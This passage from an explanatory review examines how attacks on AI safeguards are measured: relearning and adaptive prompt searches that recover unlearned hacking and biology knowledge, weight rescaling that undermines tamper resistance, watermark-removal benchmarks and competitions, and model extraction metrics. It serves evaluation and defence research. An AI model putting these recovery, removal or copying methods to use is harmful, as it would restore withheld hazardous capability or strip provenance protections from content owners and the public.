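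On hacking questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.2% after a strong existing unlearning method and 37.2% after relearning, a gain of 17.0 points. With MCU added, it went from 25.9% to 31.6%, a gain of 5.7 points. The gain shrank by 11.3 points, but half of that reduction came from the model with MCU starting 5.7 points higher, meaning it had forgotten less before relearning. The 20.2% starting score is also hard to interpret, since a model that avoids right answers may still have the knowledge to recognise them.

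Xiao and colleagues therefore saved a copy of each model after every pass of unlearning, up to the same limit on how much worse it could become at predicting ordinary text. They attacked each copy separately, then compared the methods using copies with nearly the same accuracy on the target subject and nearly the same general loss (the error in predicting Wikipedia text, relative to the original model).

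| Subject and method | Target accuracy, unlearned | Target accuracy, relearned | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 1.0001 |
| Hacking, with MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 0.9991 |
| Biology, without MCU | 23.2% | 29.6% | 1.0007 |
| Biology, with MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% | 1.0005 |

MCU still does better, but on hacking its 11.3-point advantage in gain shrinks to 6.6 points. The original model scored 57.6% on hacking, so after allowing for guessing, relearning left the attacker with 43% of the original ability without MCU and 23% with it. On biology, where the original model scored 64.0%, the attacker was left with 12% without MCU and 1% with it.

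These percentages are based on few questions. The full sets have 203 hacking questions and 144 biology questions, so the held-out fifths contain about 41 and 29. Xiao and colleagues score the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which is steadier than counting right and wrong answers, but a difference of four points on 29 questions is still weak evidence. The comparison also omits a rival addition called SAM, whose gain on hacking in the unmatched results (2.3 points) was even smaller than MCU's.

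Matching on general loss doesn't guarantee equal ability either. In the same study, two variants of RMU for biology had general losses of 1.010 and 1.006, but they scored 63.7% and 57.2% on MMLU, respectively. A model can predict Wikipedia text almost as well as before and still be noticeably worse at answering questions, so a matched comparison should include a test of the abilities that users need.

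### Recovery through prompts

Attackers who can't train the model can only prompt it, and a model's response to relearning may not predict how it responds to prompts. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearned models with an automated search in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a question, using the scores of earlier attempts as feedback.

One comparison covered two related unlearning methods, NPO and SimNPO. A Llama model scored 27% on WMDP's biology questions after NPO and 25% after SimNPO, and the two unlearned models had similarly shaped relearning curves. From those results, an evaluator would have judged the methods about equally good. But on a sample of 100 questions, an adaptive search got the right answer from the NPO model 60% of the time and from the SimNPO model 33% of the time. That difference is too large to be due to sampling chance.

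The order reversed on TOFU, a test that uses facts about invented authors. The search recovered 36% of the answers from the NPO model and 60% from the SimNPO model, so neither method is consistently more robust. The models were also much smaller, so the change of subject may not be the only reason for the reversal.

A real attacker would probably recover less, because the search program had access to the hidden answer. Someone who didn't know the answer couldn't tell when to stop. On the multiple-choice questions, the program also had the probability the model assigned to each option, so it could look for wording that pushed the model towards a particular letter. Running the same search on a model that had never seen the facts would show how much of the 60% is recovered knowledge and how much is steering. Repeating prompts up to 1,000 times without adapting them gave 44% for NPO and 26% for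 SimNPO, so at least some of the difference between the methods doesn't depend on the adaptive search.

The form of the question matters even without a search. Proud and Fram trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions. A weaker model then proposed possible answers, and the refusing model had to say yes or no to each. When the true answer was among them, the refusing model gave it the highest score 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

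An attacker gained less knowledge than the 90.8% suggests, since that figure excludes questions where the weaker model never proposed the right answer. Across all 159 questions, this method was correct 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the weaker model's own most frequent proposal. The refusing model clearly still had the facts, but an attacker could have done as well without it.

### Recovery as a curve

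A relearning result for one attack is a single point on a curve that plots accuracy on the target subject against the attack budget, measured in training steps, examples or money. The curve starts at the unlearned model's score and usually rises towards the original model's score. Two unlearning methods that look the same after ten training steps can look very different after a thousand.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why some of the change reverses quickly and some slowly. They split a model's internal activity into directions and measure how much the activity varies along each one. If *v* is the variance along a direction and *T* is the number of relearning steps, then

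share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k × v × T)

where *k* is a constant that depends on the attack. Suppose relearning reverses 90% of the change along one direction in 10 steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would reverse only about 2% in the same time and would need 1,000 steps to reach 90%. MCU tries to put the forgetting into such slow directions. The formula comes from a simplified, linear account of training, so it describes a tendency and can't set a date by which knowledge will return.

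A short test can't distinguish slow recovery from none. Ataee and Triantafillou used one fixed, deliberately limited attack and acknowledge that a stronger one would recover more from every model. Their attack is enough to show that RMU is fragile, but not that a method with low recovery is durable.

The budget also has to specify the data. Xu and colleagues found that relearning was fastest with the forgotten material and slower with related or unrelated text. Two curves plotted against training steps aren't comparable if one attacker had the original documents and the other had only general text.

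The number format in which an evaluator tests the model can also affect how much recovery they measure. Training programs usually keep weights at high precision, while developers often release them in a rounded 16-bit format. Proud and Fram attacked a version of Qwen3-8B that had unlearned the programming language Perl, using 20 combinations of training speed and number of examples. In the gentlest attack, testing the rounded model hid 82% of the recovery, because rounding erased the smallest weight changes. At training speeds at least ten times higher, almost all the recovery survived rounding in the combinations they could assess. Rounding is therefore not a defence, but an evaluator who tests a rounded model after a gentle attack could report resistance that would not hold against a slightly stronger one.

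### Why removing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowledge won't necessarily return slowly even if unlearning has truly removed it. The paper defines recovery time as the number of training updates a stated attack needs to bring the model's error on the target task below a chosen level. For a range of attacks, the relevant figure is the shortest recovery time among them.

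Their simplest counterexample is a model with one weight, *a*, whose output is *a* × *x*. The input *x* is either −1 or +1, and the right answer is *x*. If unlearning sets *a* to 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², so its slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, which makes the model right every time.

The weight contained nothing to recover, but the input had everything the task needed, and the model could learn to use it at once. Real models are far more complicated, but they also keep general skills that make some subjects quick to learn. The example rules out any guarantee based only on how much information the model contains at release.

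How fast a model learns also depends on how its weights represent what it does. An attacker can use little compute to rescale some weights so that the model's outputs stay exactly the same but it responds differently to training. Rosati and colleagues did this to BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, after it had unlearned a task. In a single paired run, relearning took 280 steps before the rescaling and 25 after it. A version that had never learned the task needed about 75 steps, so the unlearned model looked much harder to train than that version before the rescaling and much easier after it.

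Rosati and colleagues applied the same idea to a safeguard that avoids the need for unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous material out of a model's pretraining data so that the model never learned from it. They presented this as a way to make open-weight models resist tampering. Rosati and colleagues trained two of that paper's 6.9-billion-parameter models on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates. One had been pretrained on strictly filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

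| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an evaluator allows for rescaling. The training questions support this, since the rescaled filtered model matches the unfiltered one. The held-out questions support it less well, because rescaling only reduced the filtered model's deficit from 14.7 points to 6. With three runs that varied by several points, the remaining gap could be due to chance or to knowledge that the filtered model lacks.

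The comparison also sets a sped-up filtered model against the unfiltered model as released. If attackers can choose the fastest scaling, as Rosati and colleagues argue, they can do so for both models, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. The time taken to reach 60% is also unreliable because the filtered model as released first reached that level after a median of 150 updates but finished below it on average.

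The mathematical result is therefore firmer than the experimental conclusion about filtering, which Rosati and colleagues limit to these runs and this budget. They accept that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack, but argue that a developer who wants to guarantee slow recovery has to address the attack's training as well as what the model knows.

### Setting the limits in advance

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, fixed what would count as success before they judged an edit. Their definition has two conditions:

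loss of abilities to be kept ≤ ε

highest target performance over all allowed attacks and question formats ≤ τ

Here ε is the most collateral damage the developer will accept, and τ is the most target ability an attacker may end up with. Evaluators must check the second condition in the number format the model will run in. Collapse fails the first condition, and a method that removes nothing fails the second, so neither counts as resistance.

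To avoid working with hazardous material, Proud and Fram used harmless stand-ins such as Perl programming. They ran the programs that Qwen3-8B wrote and counted how many passed a set of tests. The loss of Perl ability was

1 − (pass rate after the edit / original pass rate)

and they aimed for at least 0.5. The pass rates for Python and Bash, two other languages, could each fall by no more than 10 percentage points, and the error in predicting general text could rise by no more than 0.05 on a standard scale.

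Edits to a single layer of the model met these limits in all five runs, and a report that tested the unlearned models only before an attack would have counted all five as successes. But when attacked, each model regained at least half of its lost performance from eight training examples.

When Proud and Fram edited several layers, they rarely met the limits. Depending on which layers they changed, none, one or two of the five Perl runs succeeded. It was hard to know when to stop. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. The damage also spread to Bash. When Proud and Fram tried to stop five runs of this kind as soon as each reached the target, three exceeded the limit for Bash first. They then added Bash to the material the model was supposed to retain, but all five new runs still exceeded the Bash limit before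 reaching the target.

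## Watermark removal: detection against the quality of what remains

A watermark detector scores each image or text, and whoever runs it sets the threshold above which a score counts as a watermark. A lower threshold catches more watermarked images but also flags more unwatermarked ones. Evaluators therefore first fix the false-alarm rate, the share of unwatermarked images that the detector flags. They then report the detection rate, the share of watermarked images it flags at that threshold. The bypass rate of a removal attack is the share of watermarked images that the detector no longer flags after the attack.

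### Choosing a false-alarm rate

Suppose a website runs a watermark detector on a million pictures, 10,000 of which carry a watermark. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 9,900 of the other 990,000, so about half its alarms are false even if it catches every watermark. At a rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 990.

*WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for image watermarks, sets the false-alarm rate at 0.1%. It avoids a common measure that averages over all thresholds, because a detector can score well on that measure and still miss many watermarks when false alarms have to be rare. *WARP* uses a rate of 0.01%. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) use one in a million in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* They argue that guaranteeing this rate under every attack matters far more than guaranteeing an extremely low one under only a few.

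Many watermarks hide a message of *k* bits, and the detector counts how many of the bits it reads match that message. On an unwatermarked image, each bit should match by chance half the time. If the detector requires at least *m* matches, then

false-alarm rate = [C(k, m) + C(k, m + 1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2^k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *k*. For a rate of 0.01%, a 100-bit watermark needs 69 matches and a 30-bit one needs 26. The longer message can therefore survive errors in 31% of its bits and the shorter one in only 13%.

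At a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million, a 30-bit watermark is detected only if all 30 bits match. *WARP* reports that, across its benchmark's attacks, the detection rate for HiDDeN, a 30-bit watermark, was 82% at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 1% at one in 100 million. The attacks were the same in both cases, so a claim that an attack removes a watermark means little without the false-alarm rate.

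The formula assumes that chance matches behave like coin tosses. *WARP* checked this for one watermark against 100,000 unwatermarked images and found only slight differences in detection at false-alarm rates of 1% or less. Checking a rate of one in a million this way would take at least ten million images.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a suspicious number of matches. An unwatermarked image should match about half the bits, so matching almost none is as unlikely as matching almost all. *LiBRA* (2026) reports that the same attacked images can count as complete successes for the attack if the detector flags only too many matches, and as complete failures if it also flags too few. An evaluator who reports only low bit accuracy would miss the second result.

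Some developers also want to know which user made an image, which is harder. If a detector compares one image with a million users' messages, and each has a 0.01% chance of matching by accident, about 100 will match. The true user's message has to match more closely than these. An and colleagues found that watermarks became more vulnerable as the number of users grew, especially to attacks that already reduced detection.

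### Quality loss at a fixed detection rate

Removing a watermark is trivial if damage to the image doesn't matter. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) notes that an attacker could blank out the image.

Most attacks can be made stronger or weaker, and a stronger version usually removes more watermarks and does more damage. An and colleagues ran attacks at several strengths and plotted a curve of detection rate against quality loss for each attack. Testing each attack at only one strength might compare a gentle version of one with a harsh version of another.

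Which of two watermarks is more secure can depend on how much damage to the image the attacker will accept. In one of Gesny and Giboulot's tests, an older watermark was the most secure when the attacked image had to stay very close to the original, but a newer one did better when the attacker could accept more damage.

*WAVES* tests 26 attacks on three watermarks (Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp), using three collections of images. Twelve of the attacks are distortions such as rotation, blur and compression. Six are regeneration attacks, in which another generative model redraws the image, and eight make small calculated changes meant to mislead the detector. For regeneration, An and colleagues used an older model than the one that made the watermarked images. This is sensible because an attacker with an equally good model that adds no watermark could just make a new picture.

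They measured quality in eight ways, averaged the results within each of four groups, and then averaged the four group scores. This procedure determines the weights in the table.

| Group | Measures | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity to the image before the attack | PSNR, SSIM, normalised mutual information | 1/12 |
| Similarity between whole sets of images | FID, CLIP-FID | 1/8 |
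| Perceived difference, estimated by a trained model | LPIPS | 1/4 |
| Change in a model's rating of the image | Aesthetics, visible artifacts | 1/8 |

The measures use different units, so An and colleagues first put them on a common scale. They pooled the results of all the attacks and, for each measure, found the value that marked off the mildest 10% of results (*q*₁₀) and the value that marked off the harshest 10% (*q*₉₀). They set these to 0.1 and 0.9. For a measure *x* that rises with damage, this amounts to

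quality loss = 0.1 + 0.8 × (x − q₁₀) / (q₉₀ − q₁₀)

If *q*₁₀ were 0.05 and *q*₉₀ were 0.65, a result of 0.35 would become a loss of 0.5, and a result above 0.65 would become a loss above 1. The loss measures how much an attack degrades images relative to the other attacks in *WAVES*. A loss of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the image has lost half its value, and adding harsher attacks would lower the scores of the existing ones.

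An and colleagues compare attacks by the quality loss at the points where detection falls to 95% and to 70%. This is the same idea as comparing unlearning methods at equal general loss. An attack that lowers detection to 70% with a quality loss of 0.2 is better for the attacker than one that needs a loss of 0.5.

Watermarks can differ in how much they alter the image, so Gesny and Giboulot scaled every watermark to the same measured image quality before attacking it. Without this step, a watermark may survive longer partly because it is more visible. *WARP* found that StegaStamp was the most robust of the watermarks added to finished images, but that it also changed the images much more than its closest rivals did.

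### When the curve never reaches the level

Some attacks never bring detection down to 95%, even at the highest strength tested. Others push it below 95% even at the lowest strength, so the curve starts past the point the evaluator wanted to read. *WAVES* records the first case as a loss of infinity and the second as minus infinity. The table describes both cases in words.

| Watermark and attack | Loss at 95% detection | Loss at 70% detection | Average detection | Average loss | Rank among 26 |
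|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, regeneration (diffusion model) | 0.331 | Never reached | 94.3% | 0.327 | 1 (tied) |
| StegaStamp, rotation | 0.423 | 0.498 | 35.7% | 0.616 | 5 |
| StegaStamp, erasing part of the image | Never reached | Never reached | 100.0% | 0.483 | 25 (tied) |
| Stable Signature, blur | Below from the start | Below from the start | 0.0% | 1.204 | 5 |
| Stable Signature, regeneration (autoencoder) | Below from the start | 0.176 | 21.7% | 0.206 | 6 |

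*WAVES* ranks attacks by how much image quality is lost when detection falls to 95%, and breaks ties using the other columns from left to right. On StegaStamp, this puts a regeneration attack first even though the detector still caught 94.3% of the images on average. Rotation cut average detection to 35.7% but ranks fifth because it had done more damage by the time detection fell to 95%. At the strengths tested, the top-ranked attack would not help an attacker who wants to remove most of the watermarks.

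Treating a missing value as minus infinity causes a different problem. Blur removed Stable Signature at every strength tested, so it is scored as doing no damage at either level and ranks above an autoencoder attack that did about a sixth as much damage. The results show only that blur can remove the watermark with no more quality loss than its weakest tested setting caused. Testing weaker blur until the curve crosses the chosen level would fix this.

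A result of "never reached" applies only to the attacks and strengths tested. Against StegaStamp, 20 of the 26 attacks never brought detection down to 70%. The six that did were all distortions, with losses from 0.498 to 1.101. Within the year, StegaStamp proved removable without badly damaging the image, which a reader of these results could easily have thought impossible.

### A competition scored by distance

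In 2024, several of the same researchers ran a competition to remove image watermarks at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Ding, An and colleagues (2025) report 2,722 submissions from 298 teams in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*. The competition had two tracks, and the organisers disclosed their watermarking methods to entrants in only one. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images while preserving high visual quality.

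The competition's *Getting Started* page mentions a "final composite score" but gives no formula. Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm*, who took part, give it as

total = √(A² + Q²)

where *A* is the detection rate at 0.1% false alarms and *Q* is a weighted sum of the eight *WAVES* quality measures. A lower total is better. On a graph with detection on one axis and quality loss on the other, the total is the straight-line distance from the corner where the attacker has removed every watermark at no cost.

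Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, describe the winning entry. In the track that disclosed the watermarking methods, it had a detection rate of 0.037 and a quality loss of 0.153, so

√(0.037² + 0.153²) = √0.0248 ≈ 0.157

which is the total on the leaderboard. The formula also reproduces the other five totals published for the top three teams in each track.

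Shamshad and colleagues also give the scores of two earlier versions of this entry.

| Version | Detection | Quality loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| Second | 0.033 | 0.161 | 0.165 |
| Final | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.157 |

Each track had 300 images, and the detector still found the watermark in about seven after the first version of the attack and 11 after the final one. The team accepted four more detections in return for better-looking images, and this improved the score. The score squares both figures, so the larger one dominates. Removing the last 11 watermarks without changing the quality would have cut the detection rate by 0.037 but lowered the score only from 0.157 to 0.153. Cutting the quality loss by the same amount would have lowered the score to 0.122.

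That exchange rate is not based on what an attacker needs. An attacker who has to publish all 300 pictures without being caught might prefer the first version, while one who needs a single good picture could use either.

The entrants also had feedback that most real attackers lack. They could check their scores on the leaderboard up to five times a day in each track, or about 265 times per track over the submission phase, which ran from 16 September to 7 November. An attacker who can't query the detector has to guess when the watermark is gone.

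In the competition, StegaStamp proved easier to remove than *WAVES* had suggested. Half the images in the track with disclosed methods carried a modified version of it, and Serzhenko and colleagues, who finished fifth, report removing it from all 150 of those images with a quality loss of 0.130. Most attacks in *WAVES* used no knowledge of the watermarking method, whereas these entrants knew the method and could design an attack for it.

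Erasing the Invisible (2024) used human judges to choose the winners instead of relying on the formula. Its website explains that this was "to avoid any hacks on quality metrics". A team that tunes its attack to a known score will find images that the score overrates, if there are any. The human check is therefore more convincing evidence of high visual quality than a low value of *Q*.

### Similar pixels and usable pictures

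PSNR, one of the most common quality measures, compares two images pixel by pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −10 × log₁₀(mean squared difference)

in decibels, and a higher figure means greater similarity. Consider a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The mean squared difference is 1 and the PSNR is 0, the worst possible score, yet a viewer would see the same stripes.

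Ordinary photographs show a milder form of this effect. *MarkCleaner* (2026) reports that a shift of two or three pixels can drastically lower PSNR without harming what the picture shows. It therefore also aligns the two images before comparing them. Alignment could hide real damage, though, if it straightens a bend that a viewer would have noticed.

*MarkCleaner* also cites an LPIPS of 0.627 and an FID of 133.6 as signs of high fidelity in images with a PSNR of only 16.5. LPIPS and FID both rise with damage, and these values look poor beside those of Shamshad and colleagues. Their first version had an LPIPS of 0.264 and an FID of 85.4, and they thought its colour and contrast needed repair. The repair lowered these figures to 0.078 and 30.8. The studies used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that *MarkCleaner*'s images differed from the originals by more than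 a harmless shift.

*WARP* raises the same concern about rotation and cropping. These are among the most effective attacks in the benchmark, but pixel comparisons measure their effect on quality badly, so *WARP* adds ratings that don't use the original image. The quality losses that *WAVES* reports for rotation probably overstate the damage for the same reason, although a viewer would certainly notice a picture tilted by 45 degrees.

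PSNR can also overstate the quality of an image. Suppose an attack changes only 1% of an image's pixels, by 0.2 each. The mean squared difference is 0.0004 and the PSNR is 34 decibels. If those pixels make up someone's face, the picture may be ruined. The study of diffusion editing mentioned above reports lower figures, around 30 decibels, for changes it describes as minor to a human viewer. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) notes that watermarks themselves can leave regular patterns that people notice in flat areas such as sky but that don't show up in averages. It recommends adding a measure of what people see when they flip between two images.

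Averaging several measures helps only if they broadly agree. An and colleagues found that their eight measures ranked attacks similarly, so they combined them. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) found no consistent ranking across three of the same measures. The findings may differ because An and colleagues ranked attacks at the same detection rate, on one watermark and one collection of images, whereas the later study compared manipulations without matching their effect on detection.

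*Where is the Watermark?* also sets a capability floor by dropping any manipulation that scores below 50% on a combined similarity measure. One of the three manipulations it dropped was a change in brightness. A picture that is too bright differs from the original at almost every pixel, but it is still easy to recognise, and basic editing software may be able to fix it. A floor based on similarity can therefore exclude an attack that leaves the attacker with a usable image.

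Ratings that ignore the original have the opposite weakness, because they can miss changes in content. A regenerated portrait may be sharp and attractive but show a different person. That hardly matters to an attacker who wants any convincing face for a fake profile, but it makes the picture useless to one who needs it to show a particular politician. *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (2026) suggests using such ratings when no clean original exists, as when the generator adds the watermark while making the image. An evaluator could still compare the attacked image with the watermarked one to see whether the content has changed.

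### Meaning and writing quality in text

An attacker who removes a watermark from text usually wants to keep the meaning but doesn't mind if the wording changes. *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2025) therefore treats low overlap with the original wording as a strength of the attack, whereas an image benchmark would count the equivalent change as damage. Alongside detection, the paper reports five measures of quality, three for meaning and one each for rewording and fluency.

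The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. If the model gives each word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. In *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks* (2025), the text had lower perplexity after the attack than before it. The attack may have improved the writing, because many text watermarks nudge the model towards words it would otherwise choose less often. But dull, repetitive prose is also easy to predict, so low perplexity is weak evidence of quality.

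Measures of meaning can fail too. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is unsafe for children" are equally fluent and share nearly all their words, so a program that compares general similarity may rate them as close. *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* includes a test of whether each text logically follows from the other, which is better suited to catching this kind of reversal.

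*Vaporizer* (2026) comes close to producing curves like those in *WAVES*. It tracks how detection falls as an attack changes more of the text, and measures meaning, readability, complexity and grammatical errors. For one watermark, it found that paraphrasing by a language model gave the attacker the best balance between removal and quality.

Other studies report detection and quality together but measure them on different texts. *SemField* (2026) tests detection after rewriting, but measures perplexity on the watermarked text before the attack. This shows how much quality the text loses to watermarking but not how much it loses to the attacker's rewriting, which may make it much worse.

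*SAMark* (2026) has a language model compare pairs of texts for writing quality, and finds its watermarked text no worse than unwatermarked text. In one test, heavier paraphrasing lowered its watermark's detection rate by 5.4 percentage points and a rival watermark's by 21.8. Whether the rival's larger drop would benefit an attacker depends on how well the heavily paraphrased text still reads and whether it keeps its meaning.

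*Look It Up* (2026) limits the attack instead, allowing changes to only 10% of the tokens. It excludes heavy paraphrasing by another model because an attacker who can do that can often generate new text without a watermark. This reasonably limits the attacker's effort, but not the damage to the text. The attacker may change 20 tokens in a text of 200, and inserting a single "not" in the wrong place could make the result useless.

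## Model extraction: what the copy can do

In model extraction, an attacker who can't download a model sends it many inputs, records its outputs and trains a copy on them. When the original is a language model, researchers usually call this distillation, though developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller models.

Researchers judge a model extraction attack by how well the copy performs, so the usual measure of success already measures retained capability, though it often lacks a sensible baseline. An attacker who collects a million answers has gained little if the copy trained on them is poor. Extraction is therefore less likely than jailbreaking or watermark removal to be counted as a success when it leaves the attacker with little of use.

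### Accuracy and fidelity

Researchers mainly use two measures:

accuracy = share of test inputs that the copy answers correctly

fidelity = share of test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer

Suppose the original model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Copy A gives the same answer as the original on 92 questions, and on the other eight the original is right and the copy is wrong. Copy B correctly answers 68 of the 80 questions the original got right and 16 of the 20 it got wrong. The original and Copy B both miss the other four of those 20, and they give the same wrong answer on two of them.

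| | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 72 | 84 |
| Same answer as the original | 100 | 92 | 70 |

Copy A is faithful to the original but less accurate, while Copy B is more accurate but agrees with the original much less often. The two models' accuracies give only a range for fidelity. If the original's accuracy is *a* and the copy's is *b*, fidelity lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − |*a* − *b*|. For accuracies of 80% and 84%, the range is 64% to 96%.

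An attacker who wants a product to sell would choose copy B, while one who wants to study the original's mistakes in private would choose copy A, because fidelity counts a copied error as a match. The second attacker may look for inputs that fool the copy and then try them on the original. Researchers call the share of these inputs that also fool the original "transferability", but they measure it in too many ways for the figures to be comparable.

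In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that no measure appeared in all of them, though accuracy was the most common. They point out that a copy's accuracy means little unless the paper also gives the original model's accuracy.

### What the attacker could have had anyway

Even with the original's accuracy beside it, a copy's raw score can mislead. Suppose the original scores 80% and the copy scores 74%. The copy seems to have captured 74/80, or 92.5%, of the original's ability. But attackers rarely start from nothing, and this one began with a free model that already scored 68%. The useful figures are

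gain = copy − start

share of the gap closed = (copy − start) / (original − start)

Here the gain is 6 points and the share is 6/12, or 50%. The formula is the same as the one for relearning, except that the attacker's starting point replaces the score from guessing.

The copy's gain should be measured from the best model the attacker could have trained without the original, which may be better than the free model as downloaded. If training the free model on public data would have raised its score to 72%, the original's answers contributed only 2 points, or 25% of the 8-point gap between that score and the original's. This share is also unstable when the gap is small. If the original is only 2 points ahead of the starting model, a one-point error in the copy's score changes the share by 50 percentage points, so a report should give the scores of the starting model, the copy and the original.

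In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested how much an attacker gains by copying a model. They gave the attacker part of the original model's training data without the labels and let it query the original for them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an attacker with 10% of the data trained a copy that scored 79.2%, compared with 95.5% for the original. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the copy scored 77.9% and the original 83.6%.

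Shafran and colleagues got nearly identical results from these apparently successful thefts when they trained the same models on the true labels instead of the original's outputs. The models didn't learn any faster from the original's outputs either. The thefts would have saved an attacker the price of labelling, but an attacker who already had the labels would have gained almost nothing.

Attackers with little relevant data did benefit from querying the original model with other images. This improved performance by up to 50% for an attacker holding 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, but by at most 1.4% for one holding half of it. The original can also be the cheapest source of labels in fields such as medicine, where experts are expensive. When the original is a leading language model, it is probably also the cheapest source of long answers, which a copier can't buy from a labelling service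 for a few cents each.

Most papers on extraction attacks don't give enough information to calculate the gain. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 29 of the 47 papers didn't say whether the copy started from pre-trained weights. Of the other 18, nine trained the copy from scratch, seven used pre-trained weights and two tried both. A copy that starts with general knowledge of images may score well for reasons that have little to do with the model it imitates.

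### What the queries buy

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) defines query efficiency as the ability to gain the most information from the fewest queries. Papers usually report a query budget instead, which is the maximum number of queries allowed. The copy may have stopped improving long before the attack reached that limit. If an attack closes 48% of the gap after 10,000 queries and 50% after 100,000, reporting only the final result leaves out that a tenth of the queries achieved almost as much.

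A raw query count also doesn't reflect how hard the original was to build. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore divide the number of queries by the number of examples in the original's training set. Most attacks that used real images needed between 0.01 and 1 query per training example. Attacks that generate artificial images often send millions of queries, or at least 100 per training example.

At that rate, copying a model can cost more than labelling the training data oneself. Shafran and colleagues estimated that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attack with 20 million queries would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00012. An attacker who needed just 3,000 queries could pay up to $0.80 for each. This second comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, though, because 3,000 images are only 5% of the data, and a copy trained on twice as many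 still fell 16 points short of the original.

Choosing queries cleverly may not help much. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, compared two ways of choosing prompts for copying a language model: concentrating on prompts where the copy and the original disagreed, and drawing at random from each category of prompt. The targeted method didn't consistently do better.

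### Whether faithful copies behave alike

A copy with 96% fidelity still differs from the original on one case in 25, and two such copies can differ from it on different cases. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied how much this matters. Model multiplicity means that many models can fit the same data about equally well yet disagree on individual cases.

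They extracted one copy for each combination of task and attack, then made thousands of variants by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its internal units. They measured disagreement in two main ways:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one variant disagrees with the copy.
- *Discrepancy* is the share of cases on which the most divergent single variant disagrees with the copy.

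On chest X-rays for pneumonia, fidelity to the original stayed close to 0.96. Ambiguity ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, meaning that up to 74% of patients would get a different result from at least one variant. Discrepancy stayed below 0.044, so no single variant changed the result for more than 4.4% of patients.

Baltz and colleagues conclude that high fidelity doesn't make a stolen model interchangeable with its source. This is less dramatic than it looks from the ambiguity figures, because ambiguity grows with the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants disagreed with the copy on a different two cases out of 10,000, ambiguity would be 100% and discrepancy 0.02%. Something close to this happened on a census task about who had moved house, where ambiguity reached 1.00 while discrepancy was near zero.

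Discrepancy is more relevant to an attacker, who will normally use one copy. For income prediction, it was 8 to 10% even among the variants closest to the copy, which is enough to matter if the predictions decide who gets a loan. Variants with similar fidelity also treated racial groups differently on some of the census tasks. However, the variants are damaged versions of one copy, not the results of separate thefts. Switching off units in the original in the same way would show how much of the disagreement comes from copying.

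### A defence that leaves the top answer alone

Many classifiers return a probability for every class as well as the top class. These probabilities can help someone copy the model, because they show which wrong answers it rated as plausible. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) distorts the probabilities to make them worse training data for a copy, but limits the distortion for each image so that the top class never changes.

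They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The table gives results at the highest strength in their main tests. In the last row, the copier discards the probabilities and trains only on the top class.

| | CIFAR-100, undefended | CIFAR-100, defended | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original's accuracy | 71.2% | 71.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
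| Copy's fidelity | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
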